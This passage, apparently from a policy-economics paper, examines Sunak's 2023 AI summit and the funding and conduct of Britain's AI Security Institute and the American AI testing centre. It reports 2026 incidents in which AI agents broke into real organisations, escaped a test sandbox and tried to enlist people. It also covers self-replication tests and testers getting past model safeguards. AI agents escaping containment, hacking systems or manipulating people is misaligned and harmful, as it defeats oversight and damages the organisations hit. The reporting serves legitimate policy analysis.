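The American and Chinese governments both signed the summit's declaration, which was still unusual for a text about AI. Sunak had announced the summit less than five months earlier.

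### What Sunak got in return

The summit led the news in Britain and brought Sunak attention. On its second evening he interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London, and some of the coverage was unkind about a prime minister acting as a chat-show host for a billionaire.

Sunak's diplomatic gains were mixed. Vice-President Kamala Harris, Italy's prime minister Giorgia Meloni and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission attended, but Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz did not. Biden signed his own executive order on AI two days before the summit, and the United States announced its own testing institute the same week, which somewhat weakened Britain's claim to lead. Even so, it is hard to think of another subject on which Sunak could have brought these people together.

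There is no sign that the summit won Sunak votes. Labour led the Conservatives by 15 to 20 points in most polls before the summit and by about as much at the end of the year, while his personal ratings got worse. Polls can't isolate the effect of one event, especially as the Supreme Court ruled against his Rwanda asylum policy two weeks later, but any benefit from the summit was too small to see. In polls, Britons tended to favour regulating AI, but few named it among the country's most important problems. In July 2024 the Conservatives won 121 seats, the fewest in their history, after a campaign that hardly touched on AI.

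That leaves his later career. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists seven posts after he left office:

| Organisation | Role | Date of ACOBA's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Speakers Bureau | Speaker | December 2024 |
| Hoover Institution, Stanford | Visiting fellow and adviser | January 2025 |
| Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford | Member of its World Leaders' Circle | January 2025 |
| The Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife | Trustee | February 2025 |
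| Goldman Sachs | Senior adviser | May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Senior adviser | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Senior adviser | October 2025 |

In October 2025, Anthropic and Microsoft each announced a part-time role for Sunak. Both companies had a large stake in how Britain treated AI, and Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. Hersey (2025) reported in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns* that the moves had alarmed the watchdog.

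ACOBA's conditions were nearly identical for the two companies. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for them, initiate contact with it on their behalf, or advise on their bids for its contracts. He had to stick to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister. He left office in July 2024, so these limits expired in July 2026. A separate ban on using privileged information has no end date.

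ACOBA found that the Anthropic post could not reasonably be seen as a reward for Sunak's decisions in office. It also found that nobody could reasonably think he had taken specific decisions in anticipation of the Microsoft job. But it wrote that he had introduced policies that could be seen as beneficial to a company like Anthropic. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic approached him only after he stood down as leader of the opposition, and he attributed the offer to his background in finance and technology. Much of this relies on information from Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office. ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, three days after it published the letters.

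Sunak promised to give his pay from both companies to the Richmond Project, which weakens the idea that he was after money. Neither letter gives an amount. DESIblitz's *The ex-Prime Minister is paid an estimated £373,000 a year* gives that estimate for his Anthropic pay, in shares.

Sunak's government also passed a law that Microsoft had reason to dislike. The digital markets act of May 2024 gave the competition authority new powers over large technology companies, and an inquiry later recommended that the authority consider using them on Microsoft's cloud business. Passing the act is some evidence that Sunak was not seeking a job at Microsoft while in office.

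More awkwardly, Sunak, his chief of staff Liam Booth-Smith and his representative in the summit preparations, Matt Clifford, all ended up working for Anthropic, one of the companies that attended. ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025) shows that Booth-Smith took an external affairs job there in May 2025. Clifford joined in 2026 and agreed to give up his post at ARIA, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports.

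According to the same article, George Osborne works for OpenAI and Nick Clegg held a senior job at Meta until 2025. Both men left government years before AI risk became a political issue, so technology companies evidently hire former ministers who never warned about AI. Clifford's best-known work between the Bletchley summit and his move to Anthropic was a plan he wrote for the next government on the economic opportunities of AI. The companies seem to hire these people for their knowledge of government, and a politician who talked about growth might have done just as well.

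### Was the summit a distraction?

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter just before the summit that called the event a missed opportunity. They complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the big companies were invited. Others suspected that Sunak, an unpopular prime minister, wanted a legacy.

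Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more generally that when people treat superhuman AI as inevitable, governments shift their attention to speculative long-term dangers, and experts push wider democratic debate aside. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety focused on extreme risks.

The organisers replied that they had deliberately kept the scope narrow because regulators and other international forums were already dealing with bias, privacy and jobs, while hardly anyone was dealing with the most powerful models. They also argued that a small meeting would allow franker talk. One discussion on the first day did cover harms to society.

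The critics were right about the guest list, but to show that the summit was a distraction they would need evidence that the government did less about present harms. Its record is mixed. The Online Safety Act, which deals with harmful content on the internet, became law on the day of the Royal Society speech. But Sunak's data protection bill never passed, and his government left bias and workplace AI to existing regulators with no new powers. The government had already planned that approach in March, before anyone in Downing Street was talking about extinction, so the summit probably didn't cause it.

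The suspicion that Sunak was seeking a legacy is harder to answer, and probably correct. He wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation and surely wanted people to remember that he had brought it there, but he could also have been worried about the risks.

### How the case does on the four tests

Sunak only partly passes the gain test. He gained attention, some standing abroad and perhaps an advantage in the job market, but no votes. The theory predicts roughly this result for an issue that voters had neglected, but a sincere prime minister might have gained just as much.

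The evidence on choice mildly supports the theory. Sunak already had a growth framing in March, and by June he had added a more dramatic one that suited a prime minister in search of a role. But he never dropped the growth framing. In the month of the summit he announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain. His records for 8 April 2024 list a meeting with OpenAI on AI safety and another with Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, on Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to the safety of AI models. Each audience seems to have heard the part it liked. However, prominent scientists also went public with their fears between March and June, and a sincere politician would have responded to that too.

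The evidence test counts fairly clearly against the theory. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak described the worst case but also said that it was unlikely and that experts disagreed about it, two caveats that someone inflating a threat would leave out. Around the same time, government scientists published a paper which concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. Sunak did rely on a statement signed by the heads of the companies he had just met, but independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had also signed it.

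Sunak's case provides little evidence about how warning about AI can hurt a politician, because it did him almost no harm. He faced some criticism from his own party for inviting China, and his predecessor Liz Truss wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, but he kept it. He did not take the harder step of proposing binding rules, which the companies might have opposed. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, came five days after the summit and included no AI bill.

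## Britain's AI Security Institute: what it was given and when

AISI, the institute that Sunak founded, continued after his government left office. It is the closest British equivalent of the bureau in the budget models, so its budget is the obvious place to look for money that followed a warning.

The institute's researchers test AI models, often before release, to see whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether they might escape human control. They also try to get past the models' safeguards and brief ministers, and the institute funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control. It has no legal power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. It sees unreleased models because the companies agree to show them.

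### The money before 2026

Sunak's government announced the first funding in April 2023, a month before his office spoke of "existential threats" from AI. The £100 million was for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers modelled the taskforce on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce and said it would help the country build and adopt safe AI and stay competitive.

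When the taskforce became AISI in November 2023, the government promised to repeat its 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. The condition gave AISI a reason to keep finding dangers, but the government promised only to keep funding steady, and did so when Sunak's enthusiasm was at its height. Four months later, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* announced £50 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for AI and data science. It included a progress report on AISI but no new money for it.

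In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed AISI until 2026, gave the institute £66 million out of a research budget of £13.9 billion for the coming year (DSIT, 2025). That June Labour's Treasury set aside a further £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025), this was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the growth plan that Matt Clifford wrote. In October DSIT (2025) spread the £240 million evenly over four years.

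| Announced | Money | Period | Share of the department's research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money, with no yearly split | About 0.7% of one year's budget at the 2025/26 level |
| April 2025 | £66 million | 2025/26 | 0.47% of £13.9 billion |
| June 2025 | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 0.41% of £58.5 billion |
| October 2026 | £120 million extra | The Treasury gave no years | Another 0.2% of the £58.5 billion, if AISI spends it by 2029/30 |

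The 2025 plan cut AISI's budget by £6 million, or 9 per cent, in the first year and made no allowance for inflation after that. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26, 16 per cent less than AISI had that year. Over the same four years, the department's total research budget was to grow in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes end the period with less cash than in 2025/26. DSIT attributed the fall in EU money to a guarantee scheme that was winding down and a correction built into the EU agreement, but said only that AISI's funding would "maintain current operations".

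The plan is hard to reconcile with the idea that talking about AI risk was a good way to raise money in Whitehall. By then AISI had been publishing worrying test results for more than a year, yet ministers had decided it was big enough. They did have money for security, since the same spending review gave the UK's intelligence agencies a real-terms rise of £600 million.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research, increasing the four-year plan by half. If the Treasury pays it evenly over the three years from April 2027, AISI's annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If payments start in the current year, it will rise to £90 million. A month after the Budget, the Associated Press put AISI's annual budget at about eight times the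 US centre's $10 million, or roughly £60 million. The new money had probably not started to arrive, or the Associated Press was using the old figure.

### A small unit near the prime minister

Hogarth, who still chairs the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in 2023 that when he took over the taskforce the department employed one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff. In October 2026 AISI claimed on its website to have over 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The site still described AISI as part of DSIT, which the government had abolished in July, so the staff number may be out of date too.

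AISI pays far more than the civil service usually does. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. This combined an ordinary civil service salary with an allowance for technical talent, which at the top grade was larger than the salary. The leading AI companies pay several times as much, so AISI also attracts recruits with "priority access to top models", plenty of computing power, and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup" inside government.

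Even if all 100 technical staff had earned the top rate in 2025/26, their pay would have come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, grants and contractors. DSIT's tables give one line for the whole institute, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI has the kind of spare money that Migué and Bélanger expected officials to want. Running large AI models through thousands of tests is expensive, and that alone may explain why the budget is so much larger than technical staff pay.

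The institute has grown closer to the prime minister at times when its budget was not growing. In 2025 Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who wrote to Burnham in November 2026, had earlier advised Sunak in Downing Street. On 22 July 2026 Burnham moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. He also set up an AI taskforce at the centre of government with its own prime ministerial adviser (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, got a seat in cabinet, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

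Between 2023 and the summer of 2026, AISI looked much more like Dunleavy's bureau than Niskanen's budget-maximiser, which would have used those years to build a large testing operation. AISI was small and senior, did research instead of routine inspection, gave some of the work to outsiders through grants, and gained access to power while its planned budget shrank.

But the fit is weaker evidence about the staff's motives than it seems, because ministers chose this shape for the taskforce in 2023, before it had any staff who could have influenced the choice. There is also little sign that AISI's leaders lobbied for the move in 2026. The Cabinet Office explained the changes mainly as a way to unlock AI's benefits for growth and public services. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random,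 which suggests he hadn't asked for the move.

Carpenter's model of reputation also explains much about AISI. The institute does technical work that no other British body can do, and since 2024 it has given away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so that other researchers can check its methods. It also published an investigation of its worst mistake, which came to light in the summer of 2026.

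### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated separately that month and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported that at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

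AISI had an incident as well. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed the institute beside the two companies. He said that, across the cases, one agent had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, and some had tried to get real people to do things for them, for example by putting malicious code online. When AISI discovered its own case, it stopped the relevant work and published what it found. It then began to restrict its agents' internet access and to monitor tests as they ran.

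Narayan gave MPs several reasons for calm. Every incident happened during testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some agents had impossible tasks, and others had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting on that premise after they reached the real internet. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. He thought existing security practice would "almost certainly" have prevented every incident. A minister who wanted to inflate the threat could have left all this out. He also noted that the organisations the agents got into had met their own countries' security standards, which makes the incidents harder to dismiss.

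The extra £120 million came about three months after the break-ins. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, put the money in the context of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and a newer scare over PHP, a widely used programming language. On 22 October governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP. Those flaws can't explain the money, since a Treasury does not normally add £120 million to a Budget in two days, but they must have made the spending easier to defend.

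The timing of the October 2026 Budget doesn't show whether the break-ins or AISI's warnings moved the Treasury. AISI published its most alarming results on hacking in April and May 2026, and the October Budget was the first one after them. Ministers had set the institute's funding in 2025 for the next four years, so there was no routine way for a warning in May to bring in money by June. A Treasury moved by the test results alone would probably have acted in October too. The rest of the package is better evidence that the break-ins mattered. According to Professional Security (2026), it included £40 million for a new unit to investigate "rogue agentic incidents", which is unlikely to have been proposed before that summer.

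Between the flat plan and the increase, Britain also got a new prime minister, who took office in July and gave AI more weight in government in his first days, before most of the break-ins were public. The technology industry had also asked for more money for AISI. Its trade body, techUK, had requested it in a submission to the Treasury, and called the increase "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). It argued that AISI is a source of expertise and gives Britain credibility abroad. Companies might also prefer a well-funded tester with no legal powers to a regulator, though techUK did not say so.

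It is unknown whether AISI used the break-ins to ask for more money, because departments bid for funding in private. The timing is still uncomfortable, since AISI got a large budget increase within months of losing control of an agent in its own tests. Public choice economists often complain that governments reward failing agencies with bigger budgets. But the failure also showed that safe testing was harder and more expensive than AISI had assumed, and the government would have had to pay for that anyway if it wanted the testing to continue.

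### Were the warnings accurate?

AISI's published findings are easier to judge than its motives, because some are old enough that they can be checked against outside research or later events.

The finding that ministers quote most is about the length of hacking tasks. AISI measures a task by how long it would take a human expert, then finds the longest one that a model can complete reliably. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, as Narayan told MPs, the estimate was every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of even that trend, so the first warning was too mild. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which covered software work more generally, had already found a doubling time of about four months for 2024 and early 2025. The two series use different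 tasks and levels of reliability, so they should not match exactly, but AISI's decision to publish the slower estimate suggests that it was not trying to frighten its sponsor.

A longer test gives a better idea of a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had nobody defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Three months later OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. That makes the April report look restrained, though it does not prove that AISI's simulation predicts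 real attacks, because the break-in involved different models in a badly contained test.

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers, or self-replicate, would be very hard to switch off. *RepliBench* (2025), a paper by AISI researchers, split this ability into smaller skills, such as renting computers, stealing a model's files and passing cloud companies' identity checks. It concluded that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they had many of the skills and were improving quickly. The institute's December report said that success rates on such tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions.

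In December 2024, four months before *RepliBench*, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a less careful study, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They reported that two fairly ordinary open models had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials, but the models started with easy access to their own files, which a company would guard most closely. AISI tested a harder version of the task and reported a less dramatic result. None of the behaviour that Narayan described to Parliament involved a model copying itself, so events have not yet confirmed the worry about self-replication. The rise from 5 to 60 per cent may reflect simplified tests as much as danger.

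AISI has also published results that make AI look less dangerous than people feared. A study by its researchers in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little to their persuasiveness, though many people had expected it to make AI propaganda unusually powerful. But the more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. In 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and which cannot be withdrawn, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI had put the general gap at about three months, which is if anything a more worrying estimate.

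This record shows little sign of threat inflation. The institute normally gives the uncertainty beside the result, and where it has been wrong, it has mostly underestimated how fast the models were improving. Even its letter to Burnham, the most political thing it has written, described its main conclusion as "highly uncertain". However, AISI decides what to publish, so readers can check the findings it released but cannot know whether it withheld reassuring or frightening ones.

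### What the companies allow

Critics of AISI more often accuse it of being too close to AI companies than of being alarmist. Politico reported in April 2024, six months after the promises at Bletchley, that Google DeepMind was the only leading firm to have given the institute anything like early access to a new model. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, argued in 2024 that voluntary access was still not enough and that AISI needed legal powers.

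AISI has not gained statutory powers. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Narayan's statement in September 2026, after the break-ins, proposed no law that would let AISI demand a model or delay a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder, and credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents. This record counts against the theory that warnings bring authority, since three years of test results brought AISI money once and no statutory power.

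Dependence on the companies also gives AISI a reason to say less. A firm that disliked a report could be slower to share its next model, and without early access the institute would have little to offer ministers that they couldn't get from a university. Its publications contain hints of this caution. The December report said that AISI's testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried, and that the effort needed had grown about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. It did not name either model. The companies can reasonably want flaws kept quiet until they have fixed them, so this discretion may simply be good practice.

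AISI could in principle exaggerate risks to protect its Treasury funding, but it also has a reason to be polite to the companies that give it access to their models. The companies probably have more influence over it, because ministers set its budget years in advance, while the companies decide whether to grant access each time they develop a new model.

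## The American testing centre: three names and a flat budget

In the week of the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration announced a US centre to do much the same work as AISI. It put the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that maintains the country's measurement standards. Neither the centre nor AISI can demand a model or stop a release. Unlike AISI, the centre has always had little money, about $10 million a year, even though public alarm about AI has grown and both the White House and OpenAI have called for it to get more.

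The budget model ought to fit this case well. The centre's job is to find dangers, and Americans were becoming more afraid of them, so it should have been able to persuade Congress to keep increasing its budget.

### What presidents asked for and what Congress gave

Funding an American agency usually takes two kinds of law. An authorising law creates a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and a yearly appropriation then provides the money, often in a different amount. The president's budget is only a request. Each fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

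In March 2024 NIST (2024) asked Congress for $1,498.5 million for fiscal 2025, its first request since the institute's launch. The passage on the institute does not read like an attempt to frighten Congress into paying. NIST placed it under the heading of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, among its efforts against discrimination by AI systems, and most of it describes a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organisations. The words "existential risk" appear just above the passage, in a list of topics that a separate advisory committee had covered.

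Congress gave NIST $1,157 million that year, nearly a quarter less than requested. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

In his first budget request, for fiscal 2026, Donald Trump proposed a much smaller NIST. NIST (2025) entered "No increases requested" in the table for programmes it wanted to expand. Congress refused most of the cuts. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the spending package included $1.85 billion for NIST and passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15.

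In the instructions that came with the package, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research, with "up to $10,000,000" of it going through the centre, which tests the most powerful models. The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre less without breaking the instruction. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*, lawmakers also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, which meant more work on a budget that had not grown for two years.

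The White House changed its mind about the centre's budget in the spring of 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would cut the agency's budget by more than half, to $853.9 million, with cuts of about a third to both quantum science and biotechnology. The only increase is $16 million and 34 posts for the centre, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two agency officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the centre's total at $28 million.

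NIST justified the increase mainly by competition, saying the money would speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It also said the centre would test for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Of the new money, $11 million was for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations, including the promotion of AI that protects "free speech and American values".

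The request also comes close to the bargain in Niskanen's model, in which a bureau offers a stated output for a stated budget. With the increase, NIST promised eight published evaluations of leading models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, there would be four in 2027 and five in 2029. The four extra reports in 2027 would cost about $4 million each, compared with $2.75 million for those already planned, and by 2029 the cost of each extra report would fall to about $2.3 million. These figures are rough, since some of the centre's tests never lead to a public report. Pay and benefits for new staff account for about a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and utilities. None of this looks like padding, but a congressional committee has little idea what an evaluation ought to cost, and Niskanen thought bureaus depended on that kind of ignorance.

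The House appropriators' bill for 2027 gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House wanted and about $118 million below the 2026 level, as Gates and Szakal reported in June. So any increase for the centre would have to come out of other laboratories' money. The Senate's bill followed in November. The Republican summary of it, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, listed $1.1 billion for NIST and did not mention the centre.

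Neither bill has become law. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began in October, and that a stopgap law runs until 11 December. Stopgaps generally keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level, so the centre has entered its fourth fiscal year on about $10 million.

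| Fiscal year | What the White House requested | What the centre got |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The administration wrote its request before the centre existed | $10 million |
| 2025 | $1,498.5 million for all of NIST, which got $1,157 million | $10 million |
| 2026 | No increase for any part of NIST | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $27 million for the centre | Roughly the 2026 level, until at least 11 December |

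### The people who wanted it to grow

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That is $7 million a year less than the White House had requested.

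Obernolte also called his own bill's figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he also favoured a higher figure. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

A month later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. NIST's request supports his point. It budgeted $169,279 for each of its best-paid new scientists, which is probably less than AISI's top rate of £145,000. The hearing took place the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent the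 centre's work was. But he had already proposed the $100 million in June, so the attack only gave him a better argument for it.

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other outside organisations also asked the House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, a software trade association and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation published the 2023 extinction statement. The letter is about "maintaining the United States' edge", with a few phrases on potential risks and public trust, and does not mention extinction. Signatories who believed that AI might kill everyone apparently thought that Republican appropriators would rather pay for competitiveness, and they were probably right. The groups did fit their framing to the funder in this case,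 but by talking less about danger.

The companies whose models the centre tests also wanted it to have more money. OpenAI had asked policymakers by August to increase the centre's funding and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In October 2024, AI companies had also asked Congress in a letter to put the institute into law.

The centre tests AI companies, so they are not the suppliers that Niskanen had in mind as a bureau's allies, and their support needs a different explanation. OpenAI may want a competent outsider to check its work, especially after losing control of its agents. It may also see the centre as a substitute for regulation it likes less. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a wider bill that would give the centre a legal basis and cancel many state AI laws. A company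 that faces separate rules in several states might support a federal tester with no power over it if the states lost theirs in exchange.

This is again Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, which describes the lobbying better than Niskanen's model does. A revised bill may soon test this explanation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would cancel only state laws weaker than the federal rules. If companies mainly want relief from the states, they should lose interest in the new version, but if they want better testing, they should keep asking for money for the centre whatever happens to the state laws.

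It is harder to say what the centre itself wanted. Agency officials are expected to defend the president's request in public, and an American bid for funds goes first to the department and then to the White House budget office before Congress sees it. Gates and Szakal describe both stages as ways to align the request with the administration's priorities. The centre might have asked for $16 million, or $60 million, or nothing. What can be checked is how it presented itself, and it did not use alarm. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of work:

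- the spread of AI through the American economy;
- an international environment that favours American AI;
- competition with China;
- secure deployment;
- the protection of American AI from adversaries.

An investor with no interest in AI safety could have written most of that list.

### Was it an unlawful regulator?

In 2024 Paul Winfree, who had worked on the budget in Trump's first White House, criticised the institute in a National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He argued that Congress had neither created the institute nor funded it, that the administration was paying for it with money meant for other things, and that the largest AI companies wanted it written into law so that they could choose their own regulator.

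He was right that no law had created the institute. That was still true in 2026, which is why Obernolte's bill exists. But that alone did not make the institute unlawful. NIST already had the authority to do AI research and develop AI standards, and federal agencies often set up offices without a separate act of Congress.

The claim that Congress "has never appropriated any funding for it" was already wrong when Winfree made it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, had announced $10 million for the institute in March 2024, as part of that year's spending bill. Congress has since mentioned the centre by name in its spending instructions for 2026.

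The institute was not a regulator either. NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory agency", and companies shared their models with the institute voluntarily. The voluntary guidelines have not become rules in the two years since Winfree wrote, though he could fairly reply that such guidelines tend to.

His claim that the administration had diverted $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund is partly plausible. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) says Congress created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernise their technology. The General Services Administration runs it, and NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 include $4.3 million from that agency "for IT modernization". The accounts do not link the money to the institute, but it is the kind of transfer he described. Since February 2024 agencies have had to repay at least half of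 most new awards from the fund, so this would have been partly a loan.

If Winfree was right about the fund, the institute had found money beyond what Congress voted for it, which fits Niskanen's theory of how agencies behave. The centre's total resources would then have fallen after 2025, when it had only the $10 million.

Winfree's other figure is much harder to believe. He wrote that the institute "appears to be benefiting" from $337 million taken from a rural broadband programme. NIST's research account received only two transfers in fiscal 2025, the $4.3 million and $1.5 million from the Justice Department for law enforcement standards work. The account began the year with $51 million unspent across all of NIST's research, and NIST committed $38 million to AI during the year. If $337 million had gone through that account to the institute, NIST would have had to spend nearly all of it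 in the institute's first eleven months, and there is no sign of spending on that scale.

Winfree also objected to the institute's staff. He quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher there, who in 2023 had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. Like Hogarth, Christiano was worried before the government hired him. An institute may well hire people who already worry about its subject, and this may affect what they look for. But if the staff were so alarmed, it is odd that Congress heard so little about it.

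### A year without a permanent director

The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

The same year, the centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In its spring budget request, NIST had promised four reports in 2027 even if the centre got no new money, so stopping was a change of plan.

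There could be innocent reasons. Results about hacking can help attackers, companies may object to publication, and a small team that keeps losing its leader will finish fewer reports. But AISI worked on similar models under similar constraints and published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press.

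In October 2026 the broadcaster CNA carried a report from The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the new director arrived and left. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

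In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics of the move fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being near the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Trump had just shown his interest in AI by putting his director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

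This only superficially resembles the access that Dunleavy's officials want. A bureau-shaper arranges that access herself and keeps her unit intact, but here the White House chose who would move and left behind a group with no director of its own. The case doesn't fit Carpenter's account either, because an agency that depends on its reputation would be unlikely to stop publishing in the year when people most wanted to read its work.

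### Which assumption of the budget model fails

The budget stayed flat partly because of the calendar. In Gates and Szakal's timeline, NIST was spending its 2026 money in June 2026, waiting for Congress to decide on 2027, and already drafting its request for 2028. The 2027 request was finished, so a scare in July could not change it. Britain's Treasury could act within about three months of the break-ins because a government with a majority decides its own spending. An American president has to persuade Congress, which was passing only a stopgap.

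Timing cannot explain the 2025 or 2026 budgets, though. Congress had plenty of time after Bletchley to enlarge the institute, but chose to keep its funding at $10 million.

The House Science Committee, where Republicans and Democrats were competing to offer the centre more money, closely resembles the eager committees in Niskanen's model. But it can only authorise money. The appropriators decide the amount, and they have to find it within a total that also covers the FBI, the space agency and the census. They behaved much more like the frugal committees in Miller and Moe's objection. Niskanen's model assumes that the people who want an agency to grow also control its funding, but in this case they were different people.

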